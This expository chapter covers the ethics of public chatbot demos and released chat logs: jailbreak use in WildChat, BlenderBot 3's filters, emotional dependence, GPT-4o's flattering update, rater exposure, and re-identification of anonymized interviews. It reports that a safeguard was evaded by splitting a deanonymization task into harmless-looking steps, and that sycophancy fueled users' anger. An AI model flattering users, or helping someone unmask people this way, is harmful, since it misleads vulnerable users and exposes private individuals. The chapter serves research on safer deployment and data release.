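Many of these replies were what the user wanted. OpenAI's classifier labeled 88.51% of the toxic user messages in WildChat as sexual. Some users also tried to bypass the chatbot's safeguards. Zhao and colleagues found 9,845 uses of seven well-known jailbreaking prompts, most of them exact copies of text circulating online. A classifier flagged 62% of the replies to the most popular prompt, which 211 people used 3,903 times. It would be odd to say that someone who asks for erotica and receives it has been harmed, though the reply may still affect an annotator who has to read it.

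It is harder to count the users who were surprised by a toxic reply. In April and May 2023, WildChat's chatbots produced toxic messages at a higher rate than their users did, so some toxic replies must have followed messages that the classifiers considered harmless. But some of those messages may still have been requests for toxic content, since a user halfway through an explicit story may type only "go on". Zhao and colleagues attribute the sharp fall in toxic replies after June mainly to an update of OpenAI's models. WildChat's own team had not made the service safer, so the fall illustrates how much a demo built on another company's model depends on that company.

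For BlenderBot 3, the 11,600 inappropriate messages in standard conversations are the best available estimate of how many messages unpleasantly surprised visitors. The adversarial conversations contained more inappropriate messages, but Xu and colleagues believe that many of those visitors had provoked the chatbot. People who do this accept the risk of an offensive answer more clearly than they could by agreeing to a consent screen, but they don't necessarily accept every kind of offensive answer. For example, a visitor who teases a chatbot about politics may still be shocked by a slur against her religion.

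### How BlenderBot 3's safeguards worked

Meta's first safeguards were the cover page, which had an age limit and a warning, and an FAQ page, which described the risks and gave an email address. Neither could protect visitors who lied about their age or skipped the text.

A classifier and a list of keywords checked each visitor's message for unsafe content, and if either found any, the chatbot changed the subject. This kept it out of conversations it was likely to handle badly, but it could also be hurtful. A man who repeats the abuse a colleague shouted at him may want sympathy, and if the filter detects only the abusive words, the chatbot will answer him with small talk.

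Separate checks looked for signs that a visitor intended self-harm and for medical topics such as covid. For these, Meta had written fixed replies, which can't go wrong in the way generated ones can. But they help only if the software recognizes the topic. People in despair often only hint at it, and a check built around covid might miss a question about blood pressure tablets.

If the visitor's message passed, the chatbot generated a reply, which the classifier and keyword list also checked. If either flagged the reply, the visitor saw a change of subject instead. The classifier later scored 51 out of 100 on messages from the demo. It had learned from Wikipedia comments and from conversations that crowdworkers had made difficult on purpose, neither of which closely resembled what visitors typed. Keyword lists can miss prejudiced remarks that contain no forbidden word.

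The last safeguard was the thumbs-down button. A visitor who clicked it could choose "Rude / Inappropriate" as the reason, and the chatbot then apologized with a templated sentence and sometimes asked what it should have said. The report could help protect later visitors, but the person who made it had already seen the message.

Meta could have made the filters stricter, but the chatbot's replies would have been worse overall. In an experiment by Xu and colleagues, a small version of BlenderBot 3 with no filter gave safe replies only 59.8% of the time in the most hostile conversations. After the researchers trained it to answer unsafe messages with one stock sentence about sensitive subjects, this rose to 99.4%. But across conversations in general, the share of replies that the reward model rated good fell from 90.4% to 39.7%. A model trained this way can start using the stock sentence in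 harmless conversations too.

They solved most of the problem by varying the sentence to name the topic and by training the model not to use it in harmless conversations. The share of good replies returned to 90.4%, and 99.6% of replies in the most hostile conversations were safe. This is strong evidence that the demo's failures were useful, because the training examples came from unsafe exchanges in the demo. Later users would be safer partly because earlier users had those exchanges.

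### Dependence and delusion

Offensive replies are at least easy to recognize. A chatbot can also harm someone gradually while she enjoys every conversation.

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports the main results of OpenAI and MIT's trial on loneliness and emotional dependence. The researchers asked 981 adults to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. Each person received a text version, a voice version with a neutral manner or a voice version designed to be emotionally engaging. The researchers also assigned each person to discuss personal topics, impersonal topics or topics of their choice.

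On average, participants became slightly less lonely but spent slightly less time with other people. The trial had no group without a chatbot, so the holidays or the time of year could explain both changes. Participants who used ChatGPT for longer each day ended the trial lonelier and more emotionally dependent on it than lighter users, even after the researchers adjusted for their earlier scores. These associations were small. They also don't show that heavy use caused the harm, because participants chose how long to chat, and people whose lives were getting worse may have chatted more.

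The comparison between versions is more informative because the researchers assigned them at random. After adjusting for time spent, people who used the engaging voice were less dependent than those who typed. The advantage of the voice versions faded with heavy daily use, and among heavy users, people with the neutral voice socialized less than those who typed. The adjustment also weakens the comparison because it hides any harm from the extra time that the voice versions led people to spend chatting. People chatted for 6.16 minutes a day with the engaging voice, compared with 4.35 minutes by text.

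Other studies disagree about whether companionship from chatbots is harmful overall. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) describes a 21-day trial in which 183 people either chatted with an AI companion or played word games. The companion had no overall effect on loneliness or relationships, and the word games were more habit-forming. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) links sustained companionship with AI to less contact with people and, through that, to lower well-being. *Disrupted Companionship* (2026) cites evidence that people with smaller social networks are more likely to use a chatbot mainly for company, which could explain part of that link.

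In a companion study to the trial, Phang and colleagues used software to classify more than 3 million ChatGPT conversations for signs of emotion. Most people used ChatGPT in a fairly neutral way, but a small group accounted for a disproportionate share of the emotional conversations, so the average may be the wrong thing to look at. The software produced only labels, and no one at OpenAI read the conversations. The study therefore also shows that a company can look for troubled users this way.

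The most serious reports come from people who are deeply attached to a chatbot. *CoMPASS* (2026), which presents a test of whether chatbots encourage such attachment, cites research on the online community r/MyBoyfriendIsAI. Its members described becoming emotionally dependent, losing touch with reality and grieving when a company replaced a model. People who join such a community aren't typical users, so we can't tell from their posts how common these experiences are. *CoMPASS* also cites a study in which chatbots reduced loneliness about as much as human contact did.

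Small trials can't rule out rare but serious harms. If none of the 981 participants in OpenAI and MIT's trial had developed a delusion, the highest rate compatible with that result, at 95% confidence, would be about 3 in 981, or one person in 330. Among 400 million weekly users, that would be 1.2 million people. The true rate is probably far lower, but a trial of this size could not show that.

Taking a chatbot away can also hurt its users. In a survey by Phang and colleagues, the heaviest users of ChatGPT's voice mode reported slightly more distress than others at the idea of a change in its voice or personality. A research team may close a demo when its money runs out, as WildChat's team did with GPT-4 for three months in 2023. This is a nuisance for most visitors, but someone who had been using the demo every night for company would deserve notice. The team could easily give it by putting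 an end date on the first screen.

### Testing new versions on users

AI companies routinely test different versions of a product on different users and keep the one that does better, as social media platforms did before them. OpenAI's flattering update to GPT-4o in April 2025 passed such a test. According to *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, some of OpenAI's testers, who had been told to concentrate on tone and style, felt that the model was slightly "off", but the company launched it because users approved of it.

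OpenAI later wrote that the updated model had fueled anger and reinforced negative emotions, and that such behavior raised concerns about mental health, emotional over-reliance and risky behavior. In its first statement, quoted in the forum post *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company blamed too much attention to short-term feedback. OpenAI had therefore tested the new version on people without measuring the outcome that turned out to matter most.

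Companies still have good reasons to compare versions. If OpenAI had released the update to everyone without a comparison test, even more people would have been exposed with even less warning. A company can also learn from such tests that a change it thought harmless is dangerous. The surprising results for the engaging voice suggest that designers' guesses are unreliable.

A test that might affect people's mental health should measure their mental health. OpenAI already had suitable questionnaires, which it had used with MIT a few months earlier. It could have given the new GPT-4o to several hundred paid volunteers for a month and asked about dependence as well as satisfaction. This would have been a much better test of flattery than a thumbs-up button, although it would have delayed the update and a month may still be too short for some effects.

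Larger tests on ordinary customers need a rule for stopping early. Drug trials often have one so that researchers can stop if they see serious harm. A company could start with a small share of users, watch for signs of distress, and withdraw the new version if distress rises past a limit set in advance. But watching for distress means analyzing intimate conversations. Fang and colleagues suggest that platforms identify vulnerable users by signs such as heavy use and frequent requests for emotional support. Some users would welcome such monitoring, but others chose a chatbot to avoid being watched.

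### The people who read the worst conversations

A filter that protects the public from harmful text usually depends on people who have read such text. In the BlenderBot 3 project, visitors wrote most of the offensive material that Meta's crowdworkers had to judge. The crowdworkers marked 10.3% of visitors' messages as inappropriate, about nine times the rate for the chatbot's messages. Xu and colleagues also had three crowdworkers judge each of the 2,272 replies that visitors had flagged as inappropriate.

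Google collected safety data for its chatbot LaMDA from recruited participants, including employees, volunteers and crowdworkers. According to *LaMDA* (Thoppilan, De Freitas et al., 2022), the consent form explained the study's purpose and said that participants could withdraw at any time. Google also warned them that the chatbot had no active safety filters and might say inappropriate things, and said they could end the session if they were uncomfortable. Each session was devoted to natural conversation, sensitive topics or deliberate attempts to provoke unsafe replies, so participants knew what to expect.

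The instructions also limited exposure. Participants trying to provoke the chatbot had to complete at least five exchanges. They stopped there if it had already given an unsafe reply, and otherwise kept trying for up to ten. These participants received a far clearer warning than most users of a public demo, and Google told them not to reveal real personal information.

Google also promised participants that it would use the data only for training and evaluation and would not release it outside the company. The DICES dataset, which Google researchers published in 2023 under a license that allows anyone to reuse it, contains conversations from the LaMDA collection. Unless Google got the participants' permission first, publishing those conversations broke that promise. Because Google had assured them that the setting was safe, some participants had deliberately said things they would not have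 felt comfortable saying in real life.

For the DICES dataset, Aroyo and colleagues recruited 123 Americans from several ethnic and age groups to study how people's backgrounds affect their judgments. Each person rated all 350 conversations. The median time was two minutes per conversation, so a typical rater spent nearly 12 hours on the task. About 22% of the conversations concerned race, and Google's experts classified nearly a fifth as extreme. Recruiting diverse raters makes a safety test better, but it also means asking people to read attacks on groups they belong to.

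Aroyo and colleagues write that their consent form warned raters about potentially offensive conversations and that raters could quit at any time. The form printed with the paper allows withdrawal without penalty, but it doesn't warn about offensive material or offer support to raters upset by it. It also forbids raters from sharing information from the study with anyone for five years. Google presumably wanted to protect its technology, but a rater who took the clause literally couldn't tell a friend or a therapist what had disturbed her.

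The researchers recorded how long each judgment took, to the millisecond, but did not report how raters felt during or after the work. They treated very short times as one sign of careless rating and excluded 19 people for poor work. This is sensible quality control, but it could also mistake distress for carelessness if a rater hurried past a conversation that upset her.

Without measurements, nobody can say whether 12 hours of such reading harms people, or whether counseling would help. A short questionnaire before and after the task would start to answer these questions. In the meantime, a developer can take some simple precautions, such as letting raters skip a topic without losing pay, mixing harmless conversations with extreme ones, spreading the work over several days, and exempting raters' conversations with a counselor from any confidentiality clause. Skipping would leave some gaps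 in a dataset like DICES, in which every rater judged every conversation, but statistical methods can handle missing answers.

Software can do part of the reading, as it did in OpenAI's study of emotional conversations. People would still have to check difficult cases, and they would see fewer conversations but a higher proportion of disturbing ones.

### Public testing and testing in stages

Meta AI argues that the harms of a deployed chatbot are often unexpected, so the best test of safety may be real conversations with people. BlenderBot 3's filter did well on crowdworkers' conversations but poorly on the public's, which supports this argument.

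The argument justifies some public testing, but not necessarily a demo as large as Meta's. In a small public trial before the launch, visitors flagged 0.16% of the largest model's 9,197 messages (about 15) as rude or inappropriate. After the launch, visitors flagged about 0.1%. The trial had therefore given Meta a fair idea of how often visitors would complain, and Meta had already found trolls during it. But a trial that small could not supply the thousands of varied examples that Meta used to retrain its filter.

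If a particular failure occurs once in 10,000 messages, a developer needs about 30,000 messages for a 95% chance of seeing it. In 2.76 million messages, it would occur about 276 times. The first few cases reveal the problem, and some of the others help the developer fix it. But if the developer keeps the same model online without fixing it, many of the people who see the failure bear the risk while the developer learns very little more.

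This favors testing in stages. Developers can begin with simulated conversations, such as those in *CoMPASS*, in which the user is isolated and almost totally dependent on the chatbot. No real person is at risk if the chatbot encourages this dependence. Developers can then test a new model on real conversations, as in OpenAI's deployment simulation, without showing its replies to the people who had them. Next, informed adults can talk to the model, as Google's participants did. Developers can then run a small public trial and admit more people each time they have fixed the failures found so far.

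Staging delays improvements that would protect users of the current model, and a small university team may not be able to afford several rounds of recruiting. Some harm will still reach the public however carefully a developer prepares, because very rare reactions appear only among very large numbers of people and dependence can take months to develop.

When a model gives people a harmful answer, the developer should be able to warn them, and anonymous demos make this hardest. A company whose users have accounts can write to everyone who received a dangerous answer about a medicine. WildChat had no names or email addresses for its users, which protected their privacy but left no way to contact them directly. It could have posted corrections on the site, or shown one when the same browser returned, but neither would help a visitor who never came back.

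## How people can be identified in released chat logs

WildChat never asked its users who they were, but many of them typed names, email addresses or phone numbers into their conversations. WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M tried to remove such personally identifiable information (PII) before publication. Removing or masking details that point to a person is called de-identification, and it does not guarantee that her identity stays hidden. Someone may still work out who she is, usually by matching the remaining details with other sources, which is called re-identification.

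### How a team cleans a chat log

A woman asking a chatbot about ibuprofen might type: "I'm Dana Reyes, 918-555-0142. I teach harp at the only school in Tulsa that offers it, and I need something for my wrist before the spring concert."

Zhao and colleagues cleaned WildChat with Presidio, a free Microsoft tool for finding personal details, and spaCy, a software library for analyzing text. Tools like these combine two methods. Pattern matching finds text with a fixed shape, such as a ten-digit number or anything with an @ sign in the middle. Name recognition uses a model trained to spot the names of people, places and organizations, partly from the words around them.

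Pattern matching should find Dana's phone number, and name recognition should find her name and probably her city. Neither is designed to remove the mention of the harp. If the log also shows that she lives in Oklahoma, a reader could search for harp teachers there and might find her in a few minutes.

The tools also miss some of what they are designed to find. *Trust No Bot* (Mireshghallah, Antoniak and colleagues, 2024) reports that Presidio often overlooked PII in WildChat, especially when users had formatted it badly. A phone number with some digits written as words may not match any of the tool's patterns.

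For LMSYS-Chat-1M, Zheng and colleagues tried to remove whole conversations that contained personal details. This is safer for Dana, because her mention of the harp is removed along with her phone number. But the team can drop a conversation only if software detects a personal detail in it, so her message would have stayed in if she had mentioned only the harp. Dropping whole conversations also removes many in which people brought real problems.

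Metadata can identify people even after the text has been cleaned. Some teams replace each IP address with a hash, or scrambled code. An attacker can't calculate the address directly from a well-made hash, but can hash every possible address and look for a match. IPv4, the older and still common kind of address, has about 4.3 billion possible addresses (2³²). An ordinary laptop can compute 10 million hashes a second, so it can try them all in about seven minutes.

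The usual defense is a salt, a secret piece of random text that the team adds to each address before hashing it. An attacker who doesn't know the salt can't reproduce the codes. But a team that is still collecting data has to keep the salt so that returning visitors get the same code, and anyone who steals the salt can run the seven-minute search. A recovered address would identify only Dana's internet connection, but her internet provider, or a website where she has logged in under her own name, could probably link it to her.

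A hash that nobody can reverse still links a person's conversations, so if one reveals who they are, it identifies them in all the others. A team could limit this by changing each person's hash every month, but researchers could then no longer study how people's habits change from month to month.

WildChat gives each visitor's location only as a country and state. About four million people live in Oklahoma, so the state alone doesn't identify anyone, but several broad details combined can. *AGENTDOXX* (Wen and Li, 2026) cites Sweeney's calculation from 2000 that ZIP code, gender and date of birth are together enough to single out about 87% of Americans. WildChat also publishes the languages a visitor's browser prefers, and a visitor in Oklahoma with a browser set to Welsh would be one of very few people.

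### What remained in WildChat

Mireshghallah and colleagues measured how much personally identifiable information remained in WildChat after cleaning. They sampled 5,000 English conversations, at most one per hashed IP address so that heavy users wouldn't dominate. They searched the sample with another Microsoft product, a commercial detection service, and ignored the categories it often got wrong. GPT-4 sorted the conversations by task, and its labels were right about 89% of the time in the researchers' own checks.

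The service detected PII in more than 70% of the queries. The rate was lower for translation (48%) and code editing (16%), but Mireshghallah and colleagues single out these tasks because people might not expect to reveal anything in them. Someone who wants a letter translated usually pastes in the whole letter, including the names.

The 70% figure greatly overstates how many users a stranger could identify. Most of the detected items were names of people and organizations, so a mention of a famous company would count. Many names came from stories and role-play and may have been invented. The service also mistook some computer code for web addresses.

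Some mislabeled strings were still sensitive. The strings labeled as international bank account numbers were all something else, mostly access keys for online services, which could let a reader into somebody's account. The researchers dropped the passport category because it was so unreliable, but one of the numbers in it was a real passport number.

Almost 15% of the queries mentioned a sensitive subject that isn't PII, such as drug use or sexual preferences. One user asked how much cannabis to put in a glass of milk, a question that contains nothing for a PII detector to mask. It can still embarrass the user if another conversation with the same hash reveals who they are. The Allen Institute, now called Ai2, warns on WildChat's website that anonymity may have encouraged conversations people would avoid on a service that requires registration. The site also links to an interactive search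 tool, so a curious colleague may not need programming skills to look for a name.

Zhao and colleagues would have lost most of WildChat if they had removed every conversation that the commercial service flagged.

Mireshghallah and colleagues told WildChat's maintainers about the sensitive examples they found. The maintainers removed conversations after a similar report from a team studying journalists.

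### People who never used the chatbot

Many of the people named in chat logs never agreed to have their information collected or released. The WildChat messages that Mireshghallah and colleagues reproduce, with the names changed, include a business email about a price that a named contact had accepted and a recommendation letter that gives a student's mark. The teacher who pasted in the letter could accept the risk of publication for himself but not for the student, who can't ask for the letter's removal without knowing that it is in the dataset.

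*Developing Story* (Brigham, Gao and colleagues, 2024) reports a more serious case. The researchers searched an early version of WildChat, with 650,000 conversations, for messages containing at least four types of PII. In these messages, they noticed that people at two local news organizations were using the chatbot to write articles. They found more conversations by searching for the places the organizations covered, then looked for the chatbot's sentences on the organizations' websites.

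Researchers matched 78 conversations to 111 published articles. In a typical case, about 62% of the words in the chatbot's draft reappeared in the same order in the article. Most of the articles came out on the day of the conversation or the day after.

These matches required little skill, because the journalists had published what the chatbot wrote for them. The same could happen to anyone who uses a public chatbot to draft a blog post, press release or speech that later appears under their name. Removing names from the conversation wouldn't prevent this, because the remaining text is enough to find the published version.

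One user had pasted in a complete WhatsApp conversation with a source, including the source's phone number and details about their children, such as health conditions. Pattern matching should catch a phone number, so missing this one is more surprising than missing a mention of a harp teacher. The source may have been happy to talk to a reporter, but that doesn't mean they agreed to appear in a public dataset.

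Brigham and colleagues did not name the news organizations, but they acknowledge that the quoted passages could identify them. WildChat's maintainers removed the conversations from the public version after the researchers reported their findings. This was the right response, but it depended on researchers having time to read thousands of messages.

### The Anthropic Interviewer dataset

On December 4, 2025, Anthropic published 1,250 transcripts of interviews about how people use AI at work. Its AI system, Anthropic Interviewer, had interviewed 1,000 people from the general workforce, 125 scientists and 125 people in creative jobs. Anthropic had redacted some details.

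In *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers*, Li (2026) tried to identify the scientists. The interviewer had asked each of them to describe a recent research project from the first idea to the final result. If a project led to a publication, there is a public record of it that names its authors.

Li used a language model to pick out the interviews that mentioned published work, which left 24. An AI agent with web search then looked for publications that fitted each description and rated its confidence in each match. It rated its confidence as very high for seven interviews. Li checked these matches by hand and accepted six. The seventh interview was probably about a project still under review at a journal, though the agent had found earlier papers by mostly the same people. Each attempt cost less than $0.50 and took about four minutes.

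The six matches are a quarter of the interviews that mentioned published work, but only about 5% of the 125 scientists. Some matches reveal more than others. A paper with five authors narrows the possible interviewees to five people, while a doctoral thesis narrows them to one.

The scientists had reasons to want privacy. Some had admitted doubting their technical skills or criticized colleagues. Others described uses of AI that might break the rules of a journal or an employer. Li points out that the risk of identification grows over time, because each new publication gives a searcher something else to match.

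Li wrote to Anthropic the day after the release and suggested that it hide the dataset at least temporarily, explain the problem to participants and ask for their consent again. Anthropic replied that participants had consented to the public release of their raw transcripts, and that it had advised them not to share identifying information if they wanted to stay anonymous. It described the redaction as "an additional courtesy, not a privacy safeguard". It also edited the dataset's description to clarify that the consent covered raw transcripts. By January 8, 2026, it had taken no further action.

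Anthropic's reply has some merit. Adults can choose to speak on the record, and permission to publish a raw transcript is broader than anything BlenderBot 3's visitors agreed to. But the interviewer's questions called for the details that identified people, and in several cases its follow-up questions drew out more. A participant who wanted to stay anonymous had to keep withholding details from a system designed to make her talk. She also had to guess which details would identify her, and few scientists would think of their research methods as personal information.

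In the workforce interviews, the system also told people that "anything you share won't be personally attributed to you". Read narrowly, this promise covers only what Anthropic itself would do, but participants could easily have taken it to mean that nobody would find out who they were. Li notes that Anthropic hasn't disclosed the full consent process, so outsiders can't judge how clearly it explained the risk.

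### Larger tests and the missing answer key

Wen and Li later searched for all 1,250 interviewees. The first pass produced 124 confident answers, but in 60 of them the model had found Anthropic's dataset online, and in three it had found a business. Where the model had named a person, they ran the search up to four times and kept the match only if the same name came up at least three times. That left 43 matches, or 3.4% of the interviews. The rate was higher among the scientists than in the other groups. Wen and Li also report that Lermen and colleagues, using another method on the same dataset, identified 9 of 33 scientists.

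None of these teams had a list of who the interviewees really were. Repeating a search filters out lucky guesses, but a model can make the same mistake four times if the wrong person fits the description well. The count could also be too low, because most of the searches used a fairly small model and a stronger one might find people it missed. Researchers could check the matches by asking the people identified whether they had given the interview, but that would mean contacting people who might have no connection to the study.

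To get around this, Wen and Li created 822 artificial interviews based on real people whose identities they knew. They chose people who had introduced themselves on the Reddit forum r/IAmA and linked to a page about their work. A language model wrote the interviews using facts from these pages, but left out names and employers. Human judges who saw a mixture of these and Anthropic's interviews correctly judged whether an interview was real 49.3% of the time, no better than guessing.

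Wen and Li tested 15 combinations of models and settings. The best five named the right person in 47% to 48% of the interviews. Three models that anyone can download did so in 15% to 28% without searching the web, because they had learned enough about these people in training. For six of the combinations, 89% to 97% of the names given with high confidence were correct. An attacker could therefore discard the low-confidence names and skip most of the checking that Li did by hand.

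The 48% figure doesn't apply to ordinary chatbot users, because everyone in the test had chosen to publicize themselves, and many were journalists, filmmakers or company founders. Even within this group, the models on average confidently and correctly named 51% of the professors but only 6% of the actors, since a research specialty may have one leading expert while a film has a large cast.

The 3.4% from the real interviews isn't an estimate for chat logs either. Most people don't describe their careers when they ask a chatbot for a recipe, which should make them harder to identify. But a log that links months of someone's conversations contains far more about them than one interview does.

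A wrong identification can also hurt the person named, who might be held responsible for an admission someone else made. In some cases the right name appeared in the search results but the model chose someone else, and in four out of five of those cases it named a specific person.

Models are also improving quickly. Wen and Li ran further tests on 143 interviews, chosen from those in which at least one model had identified the person interviewed. A small model from April 2025 identified the person in 42% of them, and a larger one from July 2026 did so in 95%. The models differ in size as well as age, so not all of the gain is due to progress. Still, a team that tests its cleaning against today's models learns little about whether models will be able to identify people in the data in two years, when the team can no longer take the data back.

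### Shared links and the datasets built from them

Some collections come from people who never accepted a research agreement, such as the public dataset of ChatGPT conversations that users had shared through the browser extension ShareGPT. *Understanding Privacy Norms Around LLM-Based Chatbots*, by Tran, Lu and colleagues, reports that the dataset was withdrawn after users' Social Security numbers and other PII were found in it. Mireshghallah and colleagues found much the same types of PII in a sample of ShareGPT as in WildChat. People apparently don't reread a conversation for personal details just because they have chosen to share it.

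ChatGPT and its competitors now have a built-in sharing feature, which puts a conversation on a web page and gives the user a link to send to others. In August 2025, researchers discovered that Google was indexing these ChatGPT pages. Tran and colleagues write that users had shared them inadvertently, and that the pages exposed passport numbers, medical records and employment histories.

Researchers have begun to gather these pages systematically. The *sharetrawl* dataset, last updated in September 2026, contains 244,484 conversations from nine services, including 114,198 from ChatGPT and 80,297 from Grok. About 31% of the links came from ShareChat, an earlier collection. Sharetrawl's maintainers found the rest by searching web archives, code repositories, social media, forums and the records of security services that scan web pages. They argue that datasets like WildChat lag behind current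 use by six months to a year and often omit harmful replies, which makes it hard to study how current chatbots fail.

Someone who posts a link to a chat on a public forum can hardly object when strangers read the chat. But a link can also end up in an archive or a security scan without anyone having meant it for the public. For example, a user might email a link to one friend, whose employer's security software checks it and keeps a record.

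Unusually, the *sharetrawl* data also records exactly where many of the conversation links were found, such as in a forum thread or social media post. This helps other researchers check the source, but it may lead them straight to the account of the person who shared the conversation.

The maintainers approve each access request by hand. Researchers must promise not to identify anyone, not to pass the data on, and to delete any conversation that the maintainers later remove. When someone asks for a removal, the maintainers leave the conversation out of the next weekly version and erase the older versions. They keep only a hash of the link. Hashing protects share links much better than it protects IP addresses, because the links usually contain long random codes with too many possibilities for anyone to try them all.

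To request a removal, however, a person has to post the link in a discussion on the dataset's page, where other visitors may see it before the conversation is removed. A private form would avoid this exposure. The person also has to know that the dataset exists, and no one is likely to tell them.

### What users consider acceptable

Tran and colleagues surveyed 300 American ChatGPT users to test whether, as developers sometimes assume, people object to advertisers using their conversations but not to scientists using them. Each participant read 30 short scenarios in which somebody received their ChatGPT conversations, and rated from 0 to 100 how appropriate this was and how much it would concern them. The scenarios varied at random in seven ways, including who received the data, for what purpose, and whether the user had known about it.

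On average, participants rated the scenarios 37.6 for appropriateness and 67.3 for concern. Collecting data without telling people lowered the appropriateness score by about 4 points compared with asking them first. Leaving PII in the conversations lowered it by 2 points, and not anonymizing the conversations lowered it by 1.4. Who received the data and why made no detectable difference. Participants were about as uneasy about a university studying AI risks as about an insurance company or an advertiser.

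Tran and colleagues conclude that people care most about procedures such as consent and the removal of PII. The results point in that direction, but the effects are small. Safeguards made sharing more acceptable to participants, but even when the user had given permission and the data was anonymized and free of PII, the baseline scenario scored an average of about 41, below the neutral midpoint of 50.

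The survey also didn't detect any advantage to asking for permission over simply informing people. So the results show that people dislike not being told, but not that they insist on a choice. Participants may also have skimmed, since they read 30 scenarios, each with seven details in a few sentences. If so, the survey would have missed some real differences between recipients.

People's behavior seems at odds with these answers. In the same survey, 82% called chatbot conversations sensitive or highly sensitive, yet 47% had discussed their health with ChatGPT and 35% their finances. They may care less about privacy than they say, or they may need the help and see no private way to get it.

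### What each protection guarantees and costs

A team that wants to release or share conversations can choose from several protections, and most of them can be combined.

| Protection | What it guarantees | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Masking names and patterns | Nothing beyond the details it detects | Little information lost |
| Rewriting by language models | No formal guarantee, but fewer successful matches in tests | About a quarter of the useful information |
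| Gated access | A promise from each reader | Staff time, and delays for honest researchers |
| Deletion on request | Removal from the maintainers' own copy | Little, but the person has to find out and ask |
| Publishing only aggregates | Outsiders never read a conversation | Nobody else can train on the data or check the results |
| Differential privacy | A mathematical limit on what the results reveal about one person | Random errors, which ruin readable text |

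Masking does little damage to the data because it changes so little of the text. When Wen and Li ran the masking tool Presidio on their 143 interviews, it altered 0.42% of the characters, but at least one model could still identify the person in 85.3% of the interviews. Replacing true details with false ones worked better, cutting the models' average success rate from 75% to 34%. But some models attributed the resulting contradictions to transcription errors and still named the right person. False details also make the data less useful, since researchers can't tell which facts are true.

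Language models can rewrite a text more intelligently. *LLM Anonymization Against Agentic Re-Identification* (Li, Wen and Li, 2026) presents a method called AURA. A model first searches the web to find out what makes an interview identifiable. In Dana's case it might list the harp and the school. A model then rewrites the interview repeatedly until it can no longer infer the listed facts. AURA compares this version with the original to see which passages had to change, and writes several replacements for those passages alone. It picks the version that reveals least, breaking ties by how much information each version keeps. The final text might say that Dana teaches "an uncommon instrument at a local school".

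Li and colleagues tested AURA and other methods on 53 of Anthropic's interviews that an AI agent had already traced to a person or a small group. Three AI models tried to identify the interviewees again after each method was applied. Another model checked how many facts about the interviewees, paired with what they had said, could still be recovered.

| Treatment | Interviews identified, out of 53 | Information kept |
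|---|---|---|
| Presidio | 26 to 40 | 95.6% |
| One rewrite by a language model, brief instructions | 11 to 18 | 87.0% |
| One rewrite by a language model, detailed instructions | 23 to 33 | 96.5% |
| An earlier method of repeated rewriting | 10 to 12 | 66.3% |
| AURA, main versions | 0 to 7 | 72.0% to 76.1% |
| Differentially private rewriting, strictest setting | 0 | 0.0% |
| Differentially private rewriting, loosest setting | 4 to 10 | 59.3% |

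Presidio probably protects people even less than the table suggests. The interviews were chosen because an earlier search had succeeded, and results vary between searches, so a second search would have failed on some of them even if the text had not changed. The detailed instructions did worse than the brief ones, probably because they also told the model what to preserve.

AURA is the best compromise in the table, but it is not guaranteed to work against a stronger model. It can also misrepresent people. Human judges considered only about 87% of a sample of rewritten passages faithful to the original. A conversation that a model has partly rewritten may be useless to someone studying how people phrase their requests.

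AI companies could also stop their models from identifying people, but this protects less than it appears to. When Wen and Li instructed the models not to identify anyone, the average success rate fell from 75% to 22%. In 37% of the cases where a model withheld the name, however, it had already found the name in its search results, and many answers still described the person closely enough for a reader to identify them. Li got past the companies' existing safeguards by splitting the task into steps that each looked harmless. Someone who runs a downloaded model can simply leave out such instructions.

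Gated access relies on people keeping a signed promise, not on software. The promise won't stop a determined snoop, but it discourages idle curiosity and gives the maintainers a reason to cut off anyone who breaks it. A stricter version keeps the data on the owner's computers. Because their artificial interviews describe real people, Wen and Li have not released them. They are designing a service that would let other researchers run tests on the interviews under controlled access. The same arrangement could work for chat logs, though someone would have to fund it for as long as researchers want the data.

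Publishing only aggregates, such as totals and trends, keeps every conversation out of public view. Anthropic does this with a system called Clio, in which AI models summarize patterns in how people use Claude. But the company still holds the conversations, and outsiders have to trust its summaries. Small totals can also identify people. If a report says that one user in a small town asked about a rare disease, her neighbors may work out who she is.

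Differential privacy deals with this problem by adding random errors to published results. A procedure M is differentially private if, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ only in one person's data, and for any set of possible results S,

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S]

Any result must be almost as likely without Dana's data as with it, so nobody can learn much about her from the fact that she took part. The number ε sets how close the two likelihoods must be. At ε = 0.1, including her data can make a result at most about 11% more likely. An ε of 10 hardly limits the difference, since including her data could make a result up to about 22,000 times more likely.

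Suppose 1,204 users asked about ibuprofen. A team that counts each user once can meet the stricter standard by adding a random error to the count, averaging about 10 in either direction. It might then publish 1,197. The error hardly matters for a number this large. But if three users received a dangerous answer about a rare drug, an error of 10 would hide them, and rare failures are often what safety researchers most want to find. The makers of an anonymous demo also can't be sure they have counted each user only once.

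Differential privacy works badly on text that people need to read. The version that Li and colleagues tested replaces words at random, and its guarantee covers one word at a time. The limits add up over a whole interview, so an ε of 10 per word becomes an ε of 8,000 for 800 words, which is a meaningless guarantee. In their tests, the strictest setting hid everyone's identity because it destroyed the text.

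Brigham's and Mireshghallah's teams both recommend nudging people before they disclose anything. Software on a user's own device could check each message and warn her before it is sent. The software would miss the harp, as Presidio does, but Dana might notice it herself if the warning reminded her that strangers will be able to read what she sends. A warning could also have made the journalist reconsider pasting in someone else's phone number while there was still time to protect the source's children.

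## Who reviews these projects before they start

Most protections for chatbot users work only if a developer plans them before the first conversation. At a university, an institutional review board (IRB) can require them. Whether anyone can require them for a public chatbot depends mostly on who runs and funds it, and much less on how risky it is.

### Whom the Common Rule binds

The Common Rule covers research on human subjects that a participating federal agency carries out or supports. Institutions can also agree to follow it in other research. Shmueli, Fell and colleagues (2021), in *Beyond Fair Pay*, report that virtually all American universities apply it to research on human subjects, whoever funds the work. A university will therefore normally require a professor who pays for a small chatbot study herself to submit it to the institutional review board (IRB).

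A company that pays for its own research usually doesn't need approval from an institutional review board (IRB). The main exception is clinical trials of drugs and medical devices, for which the Food and Drug Administration generally requires IRB review, whoever funds them. A company testing a chatbot as a medical device for people with high blood pressure might need IRB approval, but a company with a general chatbot would not, even if both chatbots answer the same question about ibuprofen.

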